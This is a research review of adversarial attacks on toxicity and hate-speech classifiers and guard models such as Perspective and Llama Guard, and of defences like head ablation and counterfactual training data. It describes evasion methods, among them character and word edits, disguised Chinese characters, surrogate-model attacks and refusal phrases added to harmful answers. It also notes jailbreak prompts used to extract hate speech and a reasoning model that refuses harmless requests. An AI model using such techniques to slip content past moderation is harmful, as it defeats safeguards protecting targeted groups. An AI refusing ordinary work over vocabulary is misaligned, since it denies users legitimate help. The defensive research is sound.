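Researchers can steer a language model towards text that a classifier gets wrong. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues did this in ToxiGen, a 2022 dataset of statements about demographic groups. They gave GPT-3 example sentences about a group, and it produced more in the same style. For some of the statements, a toxicity classifier ran alongside GPT-3 and influenced its choice of words, so that the classifier would label toxic statements harmless and harmless ones toxic. Because these statements have no unedited originals, researchers can count how many a classifier gets wrong but can't calculate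 an attack success rate.

Shen and colleagues used five automated attacks to edit 120 hateful texts that language models had written. They chose texts that Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and TweetHate, an open classifier trained on tweets, had all flagged. For 30 of the texts, three researchers checked whether the edited versions were "equally hateful", meaning that they were still hateful and still targeted the same group.

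The table gives results for Perspective as percentages. Valid success is the success rate multiplied by the share of edited texts that were still as hateful as the originals. It is a rough estimate because the human check covered so few texts.

| Kind of edit | Success rate | Still equally hateful | Valid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character changes | 78.2 | 76.0 | 59 |
| Word substitution | 96.6 | 73.3 | 71 |
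| Word substitution, identity terms left alone | 85.2 | 95.4 | 81 |
| Paraphrase | 82.4 | 34.8 | 29 |

Unrestricted word substitution had the highest success rate, but it often replaced the name of the group, so the result might no longer attack anyone in particular. When the program had to keep identity terms, it fooled Perspective less often but produced more texts that were both hateful and undetected. If only texts that stayed hateful are counted as successes, the restricted attack succeeded about 92 per cent of the time against OpenAI's endpoint and 95 per cent against TweetHate.

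A human check found that nearly two thirds of the paraphrases had lost the original hate. Without that check, paraphrasing looks about as effective as character changes. It needed fewer than 20 queries per text, while word substitutions needed hundreds. BLOOMZ-3B, a small model, wrote the paraphrases, and a more capable model might preserve more of the meaning.

Most of these attacks require over a hundred near-identical queries for a single text, which a platform could notice. So Shen and colleagues also simulated an attacker who trains a copy of the classifier on its past outputs and tests edits on the copy. Between 21 and 51 per cent of the resulting texts got past the real classifier on the first attempt. The attacker still has to collect those outputs, so the researchers recommend that platforms watch for attempts to do so.

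### Repeating the experiment in 2026

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the attacks on the same 120 texts, on 120 others drawn at random from the same dataset, and on 120 from a newly generated one. These are the success rates against Perspective, again in per cent:

| Kind of edit | Original result | Same texts | Fresh sample | Newly generated texts |
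|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character changes | 78.2 | 77.3 | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| Word substitution | 96.6 | 96.6 | 88.3 | 91.7 |
| Word substitution, identity terms left alone | 85.2 | 85.7 | 76.7 | 80.8 |
| Paraphrase | 82.4 | 84.9 | 79.8 | 84.2 |

On the same texts, most results for Perspective and TweetHate were within a percentage point or two of the original results. In the comparison Becker and colleagues report, success rates on the fresh sample were 6.2 points lower on average, though the attacks ranked in roughly the same order.

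Becker and colleagues found a flaw in how the original team had chosen its texts. For OpenAI's endpoint, the team had used a lower threshold to select hateful texts than to judge whether an attack had worked. As a result, 6 of the 120 texts counted as successful attacks on that endpoint before anyone had edited them. Becker and colleagues think this largely explains why the original success rates were higher. It can't be the whole explanation, because Perspective's threshold was the same at both stages and the success rates against it fell too. With only 120 texts, some of the difference may be due to chance.

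The attacks still work on newly generated text, but nearly all of that text came from old or small models, so the result is less informative about newer language models than it sounds. Becker and colleagues added three models to the original six. Two of them, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, produced no hateful texts, and GPT-4, which had produced some in the original study, now produced none either. The only new source of hate speech was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

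Newer models may still be able to write hate speech despite these refusals. Becker and colleagues used the two jailbreak prompts from the original study, and OpenAI had had plenty of time to block them.

GPT-5-mini also labelled the new texts as hateful or not. Its labels matched human ones for 87.6 per cent of a sample of 900 texts. Its most common error was to label a harmless text hateful, so some of the "hateful" texts in the new attack set may have been harmless from the start.

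OpenAI had replaced its moderation model since the original study, and Becker and colleagues tested a September 2024 version of the replacement on the same 120 texts. Word substitution that left identity terms alone succeeded on 82.5 per cent of them, down from 95.5 per cent against the old model. This is probably the most meaningful improvement, since nearly all the texts edited this way remain hateful. The success rate of character changes fell only slightly, from 72.8 to 71.1 per cent, and that of unrestricted word substitution rose slightly, from 97.4 to 99.1 per cent.

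### Disguised insults in Chinese

Chinese offers more ways to disguise a word than English does, because writers can play on the shape of a character as well as its sound and meaning. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, tested eight kinds of edit in three families:

- Visual edits replace a character with a similar-looking one, split it into its components or use its traditional form.
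- Phonetic edits replace it with a character that sounds alike, or with all or part of its spelling in the Latin alphabet.
- Semantic edits change the order of the characters or replace some of them with emojis.

The team started with 2,533 toxic sentences from an existing Chinese dataset. GPT-4o-mini located the toxic words, and software then disguised them. Human checkers found that GPT-4o-mini had located the words correctly in 98.6 per cent of cases. On average, the edits changed 28 per cent of the characters in a sentence.

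Four native speakers rated the readability of the rewritten sentences from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded those that scored below 3. The average was 3.94. Traditional characters were easiest to read, at 4.5, while split characters and Latin initials scored 3.5. These ratings don't directly measure whether a sentence is still toxic. But the edits disguise the insult instead of replacing it with another word, so a reader who can decipher the sentence will usually recover the insult too.

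Yang and colleagues found that nine language models from 2024 and early 2025 detected the edited texts less reliably than the originals. Even the leading models could fail on certain kinds of edits. Models from Chinese companies had no clear advantage over American ones.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on ten disguised examples raised its detection rate for two kinds of edit from less than 60 per cent to over 98 per cent. But it also raised the share of normal sentences that the model labelled toxic from 2 per cent to more than 30. Native speakers who examined the model's answers found that it still did not understand the disguised words. It had apparently learned to treat unusual text as toxic.

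If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 comments were toxic and disguised in one of these ways, the fine-tuned model would catch about 980 of them instead of 600, but it would also wrongly flag about 29,700 harmless comments instead of 1,980. Chinese internet users often use abbreviations, emojis and deliberate misspellings for ordinary reasons, so many of those mistakes would probably affect people who weren't trying to evade detection.

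### Are the edited texts still toxic?

Programs that replace words can't reliably detect whether the text is still insulting. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a complaint that "incompetent idiots" were running a city became one about "capable geeks". The classifier correctly labelled the new sentence benign, but the attack still counted as a success.

Some of these examples came from ToxicTrap, which two of the same researchers had helped to build. Its variants differ in how freely they can replace a word. The program fooled the tweet classifier 34 per cent of the time when it could choose from the 5 most closely related words, 67 per cent with 20 words and 70 per cent with 50. A wider choice gives the program more synonyms but also more words that are not insults, and one variant replaced a homophobic slur with "wolf".

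Suppose an attack rewrites 100 toxic comments and gets 90 past a classifier, but human readers find that 10 of those 90 are now harmless. The classifier was right about those 10, so the attack's real success rate is 80 per cent. If adversarial training reduces the apparent successes to 20, and 10 of those are harmless, the real success rate is 10 per cent, half the reported rate.

Invalid examples can therefore hide part of a defence's benefit, and they may become more common as classifiers improve. ToxicTrap changed about 19 per cent of the words in each tweet before the classifier was adversarially trained, and had to change about 33 per cent to succeed afterwards. Changing more words creates more opportunities to remove the insult.

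To find out how common such errors are, Zhu and colleagues collected 936,742 edited texts from 25 versions of these attacks. Human raters judged 88.5 per cent of a sample to be toxic and 79.6 per cent to be natural, meaning that a person could plausibly have written them. The researchers then removed duplicates, ungrammatical or unnatural texts, and texts that two language models did not both classify as toxic. This left only 28 per cent of the collection, mainly because about half of it was duplicates. Raters judged 94.2 per cent of the remaining texts to be toxic and 86.0 per cent to be natural.

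The filter also removed many valid examples. Raters judged about 88 per cent of the texts that reached the final check to be toxic, yet the check discarded a third of them, so most of the discarded texts must have been toxic. The remaining texts are those that two models could recognise as toxic, so the collection may be easier to detect than the evasions a platform faces.

Zhu and colleagues tested four moderation systems on the filtered texts and on harmless comments they had edited until other classifiers flagged them. The figures are for texts based on Jigsaw comments.

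| System | Edited toxic texts missed (%) | Edited harmless texts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 36.2 | 81.3 |
| OpenAI moderation (old model) | 21.7 | 33.4 |
| Llama Guard (first version) | 77.2 | 3.5 |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5 | 8.9 | 60.3 |

NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that used GPT-3.5 to judge each text in this test, missed the fewest toxic texts but flagged most of the harmless ones. Llama Guard did the reverse.

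The paper calls the miss rate an attack success rate, but this rate includes texts whose originals the system would have missed anyway, so Llama Guard's 77 per cent is not comparable with ToxicTrap's 98.75 per cent. The 77 per cent may partly reflect a narrower definition of unsafe content, since Llama Guard's developers trained it to check conversations with chatbots and many of these comments are ordinary insults.

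Invalid examples could also harm adversarial training by teaching a classifier that harmless sentences are toxic. Zhu and colleagues trained a DistilBERT classifier on each version of their collection, unfiltered and filtered. The share of edited toxic texts it missed fell from 75.0 per cent to 16.6 per cent with the unfiltered texts and 14.6 per cent with the filtered ones. But the share of edited harmless texts it flagged rose from 56.4 per cent to 76.3 per cent with the unfiltered texts and 75.1 per cent with the filtered ones.

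Filtering made little difference to the false alarms. The bigger problem seems to have been that all the edited training texts were labelled toxic, so the classifier could learn to associate signs of editing with toxicity. When the researchers balanced these with edited harmless texts, the classifier flagged 53.0 per cent of the harmless test texts, slightly fewer than before any adversarial training, and still missed only 16.3 per cent of the toxic ones.

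To avoid some of the doubts about artificial edits, Ye, Le and Lee built *NoisyHate* (2023), a test set of toxic comments with altered spellings that people had used online. They had crowd workers assess the texts and removed those of low quality. The spellings still caused errors in BERT, RoBERTa and Perspective, so people can evade classifiers without an automated search. However, the test set covers only respelt words, so it can't measure how often people get paraphrased abuse past a classifier.

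## Why do small edits change the verdict?

Researchers have proposed two main explanations. Classifiers may learn shortcuts, relying on words that are common in toxic or harmless comments but don't make them toxic or harmless. They may also lack the facts a reader would use to work out what a text implies. Requiring classifiers to give reasons for their verdicts might help with the first problem, and supplying the missing facts might help with the second.

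### Shortcuts

*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) illustrates shortcuts with film reviews. If most of the reviews that mention Spielberg are favourable, a classifier may treat his name as a sign of praise, as it does the word "wonderful". Adding or removing the name reveals the mistake, but ordinary tests rarely do, because the test reviews usually come from the same source and contain the same coincidence.

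If a toxicity classifier relies on shortcuts, the effect of an edit should depend on which words it changes, not on how much it changes the meaning. The high scores for harmless sentences containing "gay" fit this prediction.

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into two measurements. A word's necessity is how often replacing it changes the verdict. Its sufficiency is how often the verdict stays the same when the word is kept and others are replaced. In "I hate women", "women" should be necessary, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but not sufficient, because most sentences about women are harmless. The replacements came from a language model trained only on harmless text, so that they would not introduce hate.

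The two measurements correspond to different false alarms. If the word "women" is sufficient for a classifier to flag a sentence, the classifier will tend to flag harmless sentences about women. If the word isn't necessary, the classifier will tend to flag abuse of things that aren't protected groups, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower".

Researchers can sometimes trace a shortcut to the training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines data for guard models that check a chatbot's answers. In one dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labelled "unharmful", so a guard could learn to treat the language of refusal as a sign of safety. The researchers added stock refusal phrases to harmful answers without changing anything else. For 37.7 per cent of these answers, at least one phrase switched the verdict of the guard trained on this data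 to "unharmful". Unrelated sentences did so for only 0.7 per cent. For two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers, refusal phrases changed the verdict about 5 per cent of the time, hardly more than unrelated sentences did.

Language models that reason before answering can have the same weakness. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that one such model refused 98.7 per cent of harmful requests and 94.7 per cent of harmless requests that used the same sensitive vocabulary. The experiment tested refusals rather than toxicity labels, but the model was evidently reacting to the vocabulary.

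Reasons are a natural remedy because they show what the verdict is based on. If the only reason for flagging a comment is the word "gay", a person can see the mistake, and a training procedure can penalise it. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) used explanations of BERT's verdicts to teach it to rely more on the words around group names. BERT then made fewer false alarms on text from other sources and did no worse on text like its training data.

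### Missing knowledge

*Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (Lin, 2022) discusses a tweet that says Charlottesville was just the beginning and "we" are growing fast. None of the words is toxic. A reader has to know that white supremacists held a rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017 to see that the writer is promising more.

Replacing "Charlottesville" with "Nashville" would remove the implication that comes from the 2017 white nationalist rally in Charlottesville. A classifier without information about the rally is likely to give both versions the same verdict, even though the meaning has changed. It is also likely to do worst on implicit hate.

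One remedy is to give the classifier a description of the rally. Lin did this with summaries from Wikipedia and got mixed results. Lin found that the description of Charlottesville helped partly because it contained the word "rally", which the classifier associated with incitement. The added knowledge may therefore have worked as another shortcut, so an improvement wouldn't prove that the classifier had understood the tweet.

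The two explanations are compatible, because a classifier that lacks the relevant facts has little to learn from except recurring words. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review by Yin and Zubiaga, describes classifiers that rely on such words and cannot detect hateful intent without them.

Some successful edits fit neither explanation well. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) includes the comment "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles". Replacing "observations" with "terms" made the classifier label it harmless, although the insult remained and no background fact had changed. Few people would have identified "terms" as a shortcut, though it may be slightly more common in harmless comments.

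Small edits can also change a guard model's verdict when nobody has searched for a weakness. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a small language model to paraphrase chatbot answers. At least one paraphrase changed the verdict for half of the answers that the larger Llama Guard 3 had confidently labelled unsafe, compared with 0.25 per cent of those it had confidently labelled safe. The small model also checked whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, and it may have missed some that didn't, so some of the changed verdicts may have been correct.

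### Switching off parts of the classifier

Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for the cause inside the classifier. A transformer passes text through a series of layers, each containing several attention heads. For each word, a head assigns a weight to every word in the text and combines information from them in those proportions. In "My neighbours are idiots", a head might carry information about "idiots" to the position of "neighbours", which would help later layers identify the insult's target. The standard BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which most of those 144 heads contributed little to performance.

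Activation patching is one way to find out what an attention head does (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). A researcher runs the model on "My neighbours are dentists" and saves the output of every head, then runs it on "My neighbours are idiots" with one head's output replaced by its saved output. If the toxicity score drops, that head accounts for part of the difference in score between the two sentences.

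Furniturewala and Zubiaga call their method activation patching, but they set each head's output to zero, which Heimersheim and Nanda call zero ablation. This removes everything the head contributes, including what has nothing to do with the edit. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing an output can also disturb later parts of the network by giving them inputs unlike any they normally receive. Other heads may also compensate for the missing head, making it look less important than it is.

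The method extends one that García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) demonstrated in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a small language model that predicted acronyms. Furniturewala and Zubiaga applied the extended method to four classifiers, a BERT and a RoBERTa for each of the Jigsaw and ToxiGen datasets.

The first attack uses full access to each classifier's internals. It calculates which small changes to the words' numerical representations would most increase the classifier's error, then finds real words close to the changed representations. It can make toxic texts look harmless to the classifier and harmless texts look toxic.

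They then switched off one head at a time and measured the change in the classifier's loss, which shows how far its score is from the correct label:

loss = −[ y · log(p) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

Here y is 1 for a toxic text and 0 for a harmless one, and p is the toxicity score. A toxic comment that scores 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, and one that scores 0.7 has a loss of 0.36. The paper calls a head crucial if switching it off clearly worsens performance on ordinary texts, and vulnerable if switching it off lowers the loss on attacked texts.

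On Jigsaw, switching off one attention head in RoBERTa's layer 6 raised accuracy on attacked texts by 70.4 percentage points. On ToxiGen, the corresponding gain was 29.8 points, and the vulnerability was spread over more heads.

With so many heads to choose from, one might look good by luck, so the researchers also used half of the attacked texts to choose heads and the other half to test them. The original classifiers labelled almost none of the test half correctly. The table shows the percentage of those test texts that each classifier then labelled correctly. The last column gives adversarial training's best result on attacked texts. This method retrained the whole classifier on slightly altered word representations.

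| Classifier and dataset | One head off | Five heads off | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 50.9 | 84.7 | 42.7 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 71.6 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 23.1 | 33.4 | 35.0 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 24.0 | 39.7 | 38.7 |

On Jigsaw, switching off one head did better than retraining, and it takes far less computation. Retraining was also unstable there, as RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked texts fell from 69.0 per cent after one pass through the training data to 12.4 per cent after the second. On ToxiGen, retraining was more stable and did better than switching off one head.

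### Which texts did the method repair?

The original classifiers scored close to zero because the researchers measured them only on texts where the attack had succeeded. Almost any change to a classifier can only raise such a score. A coin toss would get half of these texts right, more than any of the ToxiGen classifiers did even with five heads turned off. Testing only on these texts makes the gains look larger than they are, but the gains aren't accidental, since most heads had much less effect than the best ones.

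The Jigsaw results have a more serious problem, because only 583 of the 7,400 texts in the attack pool were toxic. The attack on BERT succeeded on 5,026 texts, so in at least 4,443 cases it made the classifier flag a harmless text. A program that flagged nothing would get at least 88 per cent of the 5,026 right, which is better than BERT with five attention heads turned off.

Switching off a head that detects toxicity would repair these errors simply because the classifier would flag less. Furniturewala and Zubiaga themselves conclude that the most vulnerable heads on Jigsaw do detect toxicity. To show this, they switched off the two most vulnerable heads in each classifier and varied the share of toxic texts in the test set. If p is that share, T the gain in accuracy on toxic texts and H the gain on harmless ones, then

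overall gain = p · T + (1 − p) · H

For RoBERTa on attacked Jigsaw texts, the gain was 87.1 points when 10 per cent of the texts were toxic, 48.6 points at 50 per cent and 9.9 points at 90 per cent. These figures lie almost exactly on a straight line, with a gain close to 0 on toxic texts (T) and about 97 points on harmless ones (H). The method therefore repaired nearly all the harmless texts and almost none of the disguised toxic ones.

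The same calculation for all four classifiers, on attacked and on ordinary texts, gives these approximate changes in percentage points:

| Classifier and dataset | Accuracy on attacked toxic texts | Accuracy on attacked harmless texts | Recall on ordinary texts | False positive rate on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0 | +74 | −21 | −1.4 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0 | +97 | −41 | −2.5 |
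| BERT, ToxiGen | +14 | +34 | −2 | −0.9 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | +40 | +26 | +2 | +2.7 |

On Jigsaw, the method does not defend against people who disguise abuse. On a site with 100,000 comments, of which 1,000 are toxic, the altered RoBERTa would wrongly flag about 2,500 fewer harmless comments but miss about 410 more toxic ones. Raising the threshold for flagging comments has a similar effect without changing the classifier.

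The ToxiGen results are less dramatic but better evidence of robustness. With two attention heads turned off, RoBERTa recovered about 40 per cent of the disguised toxic statements, and its performance on ordinary text changed little. Its false positive rate rose slightly, so it did not achieve this by flagging less.

The makeup of the test set also explains why the paper reports two very different drops in accuracy from switching off one head. Accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points on ordinary Jigsaw comments, of which 7.9 per cent were toxic, but by as much as 11.58 points on a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. If both figures describe the same classifier, a fall of about 25 points in recall and 1.5 points in the false positive rate would produce both. The loss of recall hardly affects overall accuracy in the first test because so few of the comments are toxic.

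Zeroing a head doesn't show whether it carries the effect of an edit or generally pushes the score towards "toxic". A head that only does the latter still looks vulnerable whenever most of the errors are false alarms. True activation patching could have separated the two possibilities. The researchers had an original and an edited version of every text, so they could have copied a head's output from the original into the run on the edited one to test whether the head carried the effect of the edit.

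### Llama Guard 2 and differences between groups

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tested Llama Guard 2, which has 1,024 attention heads. Edits designed to fool BERT or RoBERTa on ToxiGen made it misclassify only 8 to 15 per cent of all the texts, but 31 to 42 per cent of the toxic ones. An attack designed for Llama Guard 2 itself succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 statements. In a separate test, the model classified only 69 per cent of unedited ToxiGen statements correctly. Unless the researchers attacked only statements it had classified correctly, some of the 1,609 were already misclassified before they were edited.

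Switching off one attention head raised the classifier's accuracy on successfully attacked texts from 3.3 to 40.6 per cent, and switching off five raised it only to 43.5 per cent. Four of the five most vulnerable heads were in the first two layers, while the heads most important for ordinary text were in the middle of the network. According to the paper, this is evidence that the attack exploits superficial features, which would fit the shortcut explanation. The paper doesn't report separate gains for toxic and harmless texts, so part of the recovery could again come from a general shift towards one label.

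In an earlier version of the paper, switching off the most vulnerable head for each demographic group raised accuracy on attacked ToxiGen texts by 51.35 points for statements about women, but by only 29.83 for statements about Muslims. Some heads in BERT's layer 9 seemed vulnerable only for statements about Asian or Mexican people. The researchers conclude that the model's structure encodes demographic bias, but the evidence is weak. Picking the best of many heads separately for each group exaggerates chance differences, and the balance of toxic and harmless texts may also have differed between groups.

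Neither version reports a new attack on a classifier whose vulnerable heads have been turned off. An attacker with access to the altered model could run the same search again and might find other words that change its verdict.

Feng and colleagues offer better evidence that suppressing parts of a model can remove a shortcut. They switched off a small set of attention heads and neurons in seven guard models, and the average share of harmful answers that the models missed when a refusal phrase was added fell from 16.4 to 3.4 per cent. Because every answer in that test was harmful, flagging more answers of any kind would also have lowered the figure, but the models' performance on unedited answers stayed about the same. The suppression also worked when the phrase appeared elsewhere in the answer. However, it removed only one known shortcut, which the researchers had to identify before they could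 look for the heads behind it.

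## How far does training on edited examples help?

The standard remedy for shortcuts is to change the training data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to edit texts just enough to reverse the correct label. They then trained classifiers on the original and edited texts together, a combination known as counterfactually augmented data. Rationales and background knowledge are worth adding only if they do better than this fairly simple method.

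### Why pairs weaken a shortcut

Suppose a training set contains 100 comments that mention neighbours, and 80 of them are toxic because people mostly mention their neighbours online to complain about them. A classifier can learn to treat "neighbours" as a sign of toxicity. Editors then write a version of each comment with the opposite label, changing "My neighbours are idiots" to "My neighbours are dentists", for example, and add it to the training set. The word "neighbours" now appears in 100 toxic comments and 100 harmless ones, so it no longer helps to predict the label. "Idiots" still appears only in toxic comments, so the classifier has to rely on words like that.

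Training on edited examples helps only with words that the editors leave unchanged. If an editor turns "Women are terrible drivers" into "My cousins are terrible drivers", training on the pair strengthens the classifier's association between "women" and toxicity, although most sentences about women are harmless.

Kaushik and colleagues tested the method on film reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable. A simple classifier that weighs individual words, trained on 1,707 unedited reviews, got 80 per cent of unedited reviews right but only 51 per cent of edited ones, about what guessing would achieve. After training on both versions, it got 83.7 per cent of unedited reviews and 87.3 per cent of edited ones right. It also stopped treating words such as "romantic" as signs of a favourable review and words such as "horror" as signs of an unfavourable one.

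BERT depended less on such coincidences to begin with. To separate the effect of the edits from the effect of having twice as much data, the researchers also trained it on 3,400 unedited reviews. Compared with that version, BERT trained on pairs was 9 percentage points more accurate on edited reviews and 1.7 points less accurate on unedited ones. It was also 3.6 to 5.1 points more accurate on tweets and on reviews from Amazon and Yelp. The gains on text from these other sources are better evidence that the edits help, because they can't come from learning the habits of the people who wrote the edits.

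### Removing the sexism from a message

Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, applied the method to sexism. Crowd workers edited sexist tweets and questionnaire statements as little as possible to make them non-sexist. For example, a claim that women are usually less smart than men could become a claim that the two are equally smart, or that women are usually shorter. The researchers discarded the 2.3 per cent of edits that raters still found sexist.

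Classifiers trained only on unedited messages did badly on edited ones. The F1 of a simple word-weighing classifier fell from around 0.90 to below 0.70. After the researchers replaced half of the non-sexist training examples with edited messages, the classifiers did at least as well as before on edited messages and no worse on unedited ones. On statements that psychologists had written to measure sexist attitudes, BERT's F1 rose only from 0.60 to 0.63.

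Training on the edited examples removed at least one obvious shortcut. Many of the tweets attacked a television host called Kat, and most of these were rude but not sexist, so the word-weighing classifier had learned to treat her name as a sign that a tweet wasn't sexist. After retraining, "kat" was no longer among the five strongest such signs.

However, other words gained influence. "Women" became one of the five strongest signs of sexism, and "people", "kid" and "person" became the three strongest signs of its absence. Samory and colleagues see this as progress because these words are more general than a presenter's name. But the change also suggests that workers had often removed the sexism by replacing "women" with a neutral word, which would teach the classifier to associate any mention of women with sexism.

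Editing can also leave traces that a classifier can detect. In Kaushik and colleagues' data, BERT could distinguish edited reviews from unedited ones 77.3 per cent of the time. This does little harm when the edits go in both directions, because an edited review is as likely to be favourable as unfavourable. But Samory and colleagues' workers only turned sexist messages into non-sexist ones, so a classifier could learn to treat edited text as non-sexist. The researchers reduced this risk by leaving half of the non-sexist training examples unedited. Results on their edited test sets don't rule out this shortcut, because every non-sexist message in those sets was edited.

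### More false alarms about groups

Several of the same researchers later checked whether the method causes false alarms on harmless texts that name a group (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*). They trained BERT with and without edited examples, then tested it on HateCheck and on posts from other sources that contained identity terms or gendered words. For sexism, they used only the HateCheck texts about women. The figures are percentages.

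| Test | Recall without edits | Recall with edits | False positive rate without edits | False positive rate with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, posts with identity terms | 56 | 76 | 36 | 43 |
| Sexism, posts with gendered words | 36 | 67 | 16 | 37 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 65 | 87 | 24 | 8 |
| Sexism, HateCheck texts about women | 43 | 59 | 32 | 49 |

F1 rose on all four tests, but on three of them the classifier also flagged more harmless texts, so the rise in F1 alone doesn't show that the edits helped. Suppose a site has 10,000 posts with gendered words, of which 1,000 are sexist. At the rates in the second row, a classifier trained on edits would catch 310 more sexist posts and wrongly flag 1,890 more harmless ones, about six for every additional sexist post caught. In the last row, recall and the false positive rate rose by almost the same amount, so the classifier flagged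 texts about women more readily but was no better at telling the sexist ones from the rest.

Training on edits to identity terms led to more false alarms about hate speech than any other type of edit, as the example of the terrible drivers would suggest. Mixing these edits with an equal number of other edits, such as added negations, reduced the false alarms without lowering F1.

The exception in the third row probably has a similar explanation. More than half of the edits in the hate speech data changed emotional words, for instance from hating a group to loving it, and many of HateCheck's harmless texts differ from its hateful ones in this way. Sen and colleagues found that the classifier trained on edits correctly classified sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as harmless. Bertie Vidgen also helped build both the training data and HateCheck, so the two may resemble each other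 more than either resembles ordinary posts.

Training on label-preserving edits can reduce errors on acceptable posts but increase them on offensive ones. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* swapped the groups named in 2,649 posts, kept the original labels and trained a Dutch version of BERT on the results. The share of acceptable posts it classified correctly rose from 72 per cent to between 81 and 84, depending on the swapping method. For offensive posts, the share fell from 91 per cent to about 80. Some of the change may be due to the amount of data, because the swaps produced at least 15,000 posts.

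### Edits by people and by language models

Kaushik and colleagues' workers took about five minutes per review, and the whole project cost almost $11,000. A language model could write the edits for much less. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human edits with edits by ChatGPT, the open model Flan-T5, and Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained to produce counterfactual sentences.

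They trained RoBERTa five times on equal amounts of data from each source. Edited texts made up half of the training data for hate speech and a quarter for sexism. They then tested the classifiers on HateCheck and on datasets from other sources, four for hate speech and three for sexism.

For hate speech, the classifier trained on human edits did best on text from other sources, and the one trained on ChatGPT's edits came second. For sexism, a mixture of human and automatic edits did best. Edits from Flan-T5 and Polyjuice helped little. However, the classifiers trained on human edits were less accurate on text like their original training data.

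Automatic edits often failed because they didn't change the correct label. Flan-T5 turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is still a stereotype but was labelled non-sexist in the training data. Two of the researchers checked 100 edits from each program for each task. Across the three programs, 57 per cent of the sexism edits and 70 per cent of the hate speech edits had not reversed the label. ChatGPT's failure rates were 14 and 42 per cent, so the other two programs must have failed about four times in five on average.

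If the sample was representative, about a fifth of all the examples in ChatGPT's hate speech training set had the wrong label, which makes its second place more impressive. The human edits came from earlier projects that had checked them, while the researchers deliberately left the automatic ones unchecked to see whether a fully automatic process would work. So the comparison shows that unchecked automatic edits are worse than checked human ones, but it doesn't show how well ChatGPT's edits would do after a person had removed the bad ones.

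ChatGPT also changed more of each text, altering 14.5 words or punctuation marks on average in its hate speech edits, compared with 6.7 for people. Larger edits needn't be a disadvantage. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits tend to be simplistic, and their own looser rewrites sometimes led to better sentiment classifiers than human edits did.

As a simpler alternative to training, Sen and colleagues showed ChatGPT a few examples and asked it to label the test texts. It often beat the trained classifiers, but the older test sets may have been in its training data, and it did poorly on a sexism dataset from 2023.

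### Generating new texts instead

A language model can also write entirely new training examples, which is cheaper still. But these examples are not paired with near-identical texts that have the opposite label, so the method does nothing specific to break the link between a harmless word and the toxic label.

Casula and Tonelli (2023), in *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection*, tested whether adding generated texts to the training data makes classifiers more robust. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 500 or 2,000 labelled texts from one of four datasets, used it to generate more, and added 2,000 of the generated texts. They tested the classifiers on all four datasets. As a control, they trained other classifiers on repeated copies of the original examples.

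With 500 original texts, adding generated texts sometimes helped, but repeating texts usually helped about as much. On a dataset of tweets about politics and Covid-19, for example, RoBERTa's F1 was 0.655 without additional data, 0.716 with the best generated texts and 0.725 with repeated ones. With 2,000 original texts, there was hardly any improvement.

The process was unlikely to teach the classifier much. Before adding a generated text to the training data, the researchers checked it with a classifier trained on the original examples and discarded it if the classifier's label differed from the text's assigned label. This removed mislabelled texts, but also correctly labelled ones that the classifier got wrong, which would have been the most useful.

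Generation also strengthened some shortcuts, often associating words such as "girl" and "gay" more closely with offensive text than the original data had. On HateCheck, classifiers that started from 500 texts got better at detecting hate that contained slurs but worse at recognising harmless uses of the same words. Repeating the original texts had the same effect. Casula and Tonelli advise against the method, though their results apply to GPT-2, a 2019 model.

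Newer models give better results if researchers make them write varied text. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to infer what kind of person had written each of about 300,000 hateful posts on the forum 4chan. They added descriptions of ordinary people and asked eight language models to write what a selection of these characters might say about 34 groups. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 67,000 of the texts raised its average F1 on four other datasets from 70.7 to 78.4 per cent.

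Part of that gain may come simply from training a general-purpose model for the task. A RoBERTa classifier that already specialised in hate speech improved by only about 3 points, to 78.1. One of the four datasets was the collection from *HATEBENCH*, which also contains machine-written statements about 34 groups, so it is fairly similar to the training data. All four datasets contain ordinary, unedited text, so a higher score on them doesn't show that a classifier is harder to evade.

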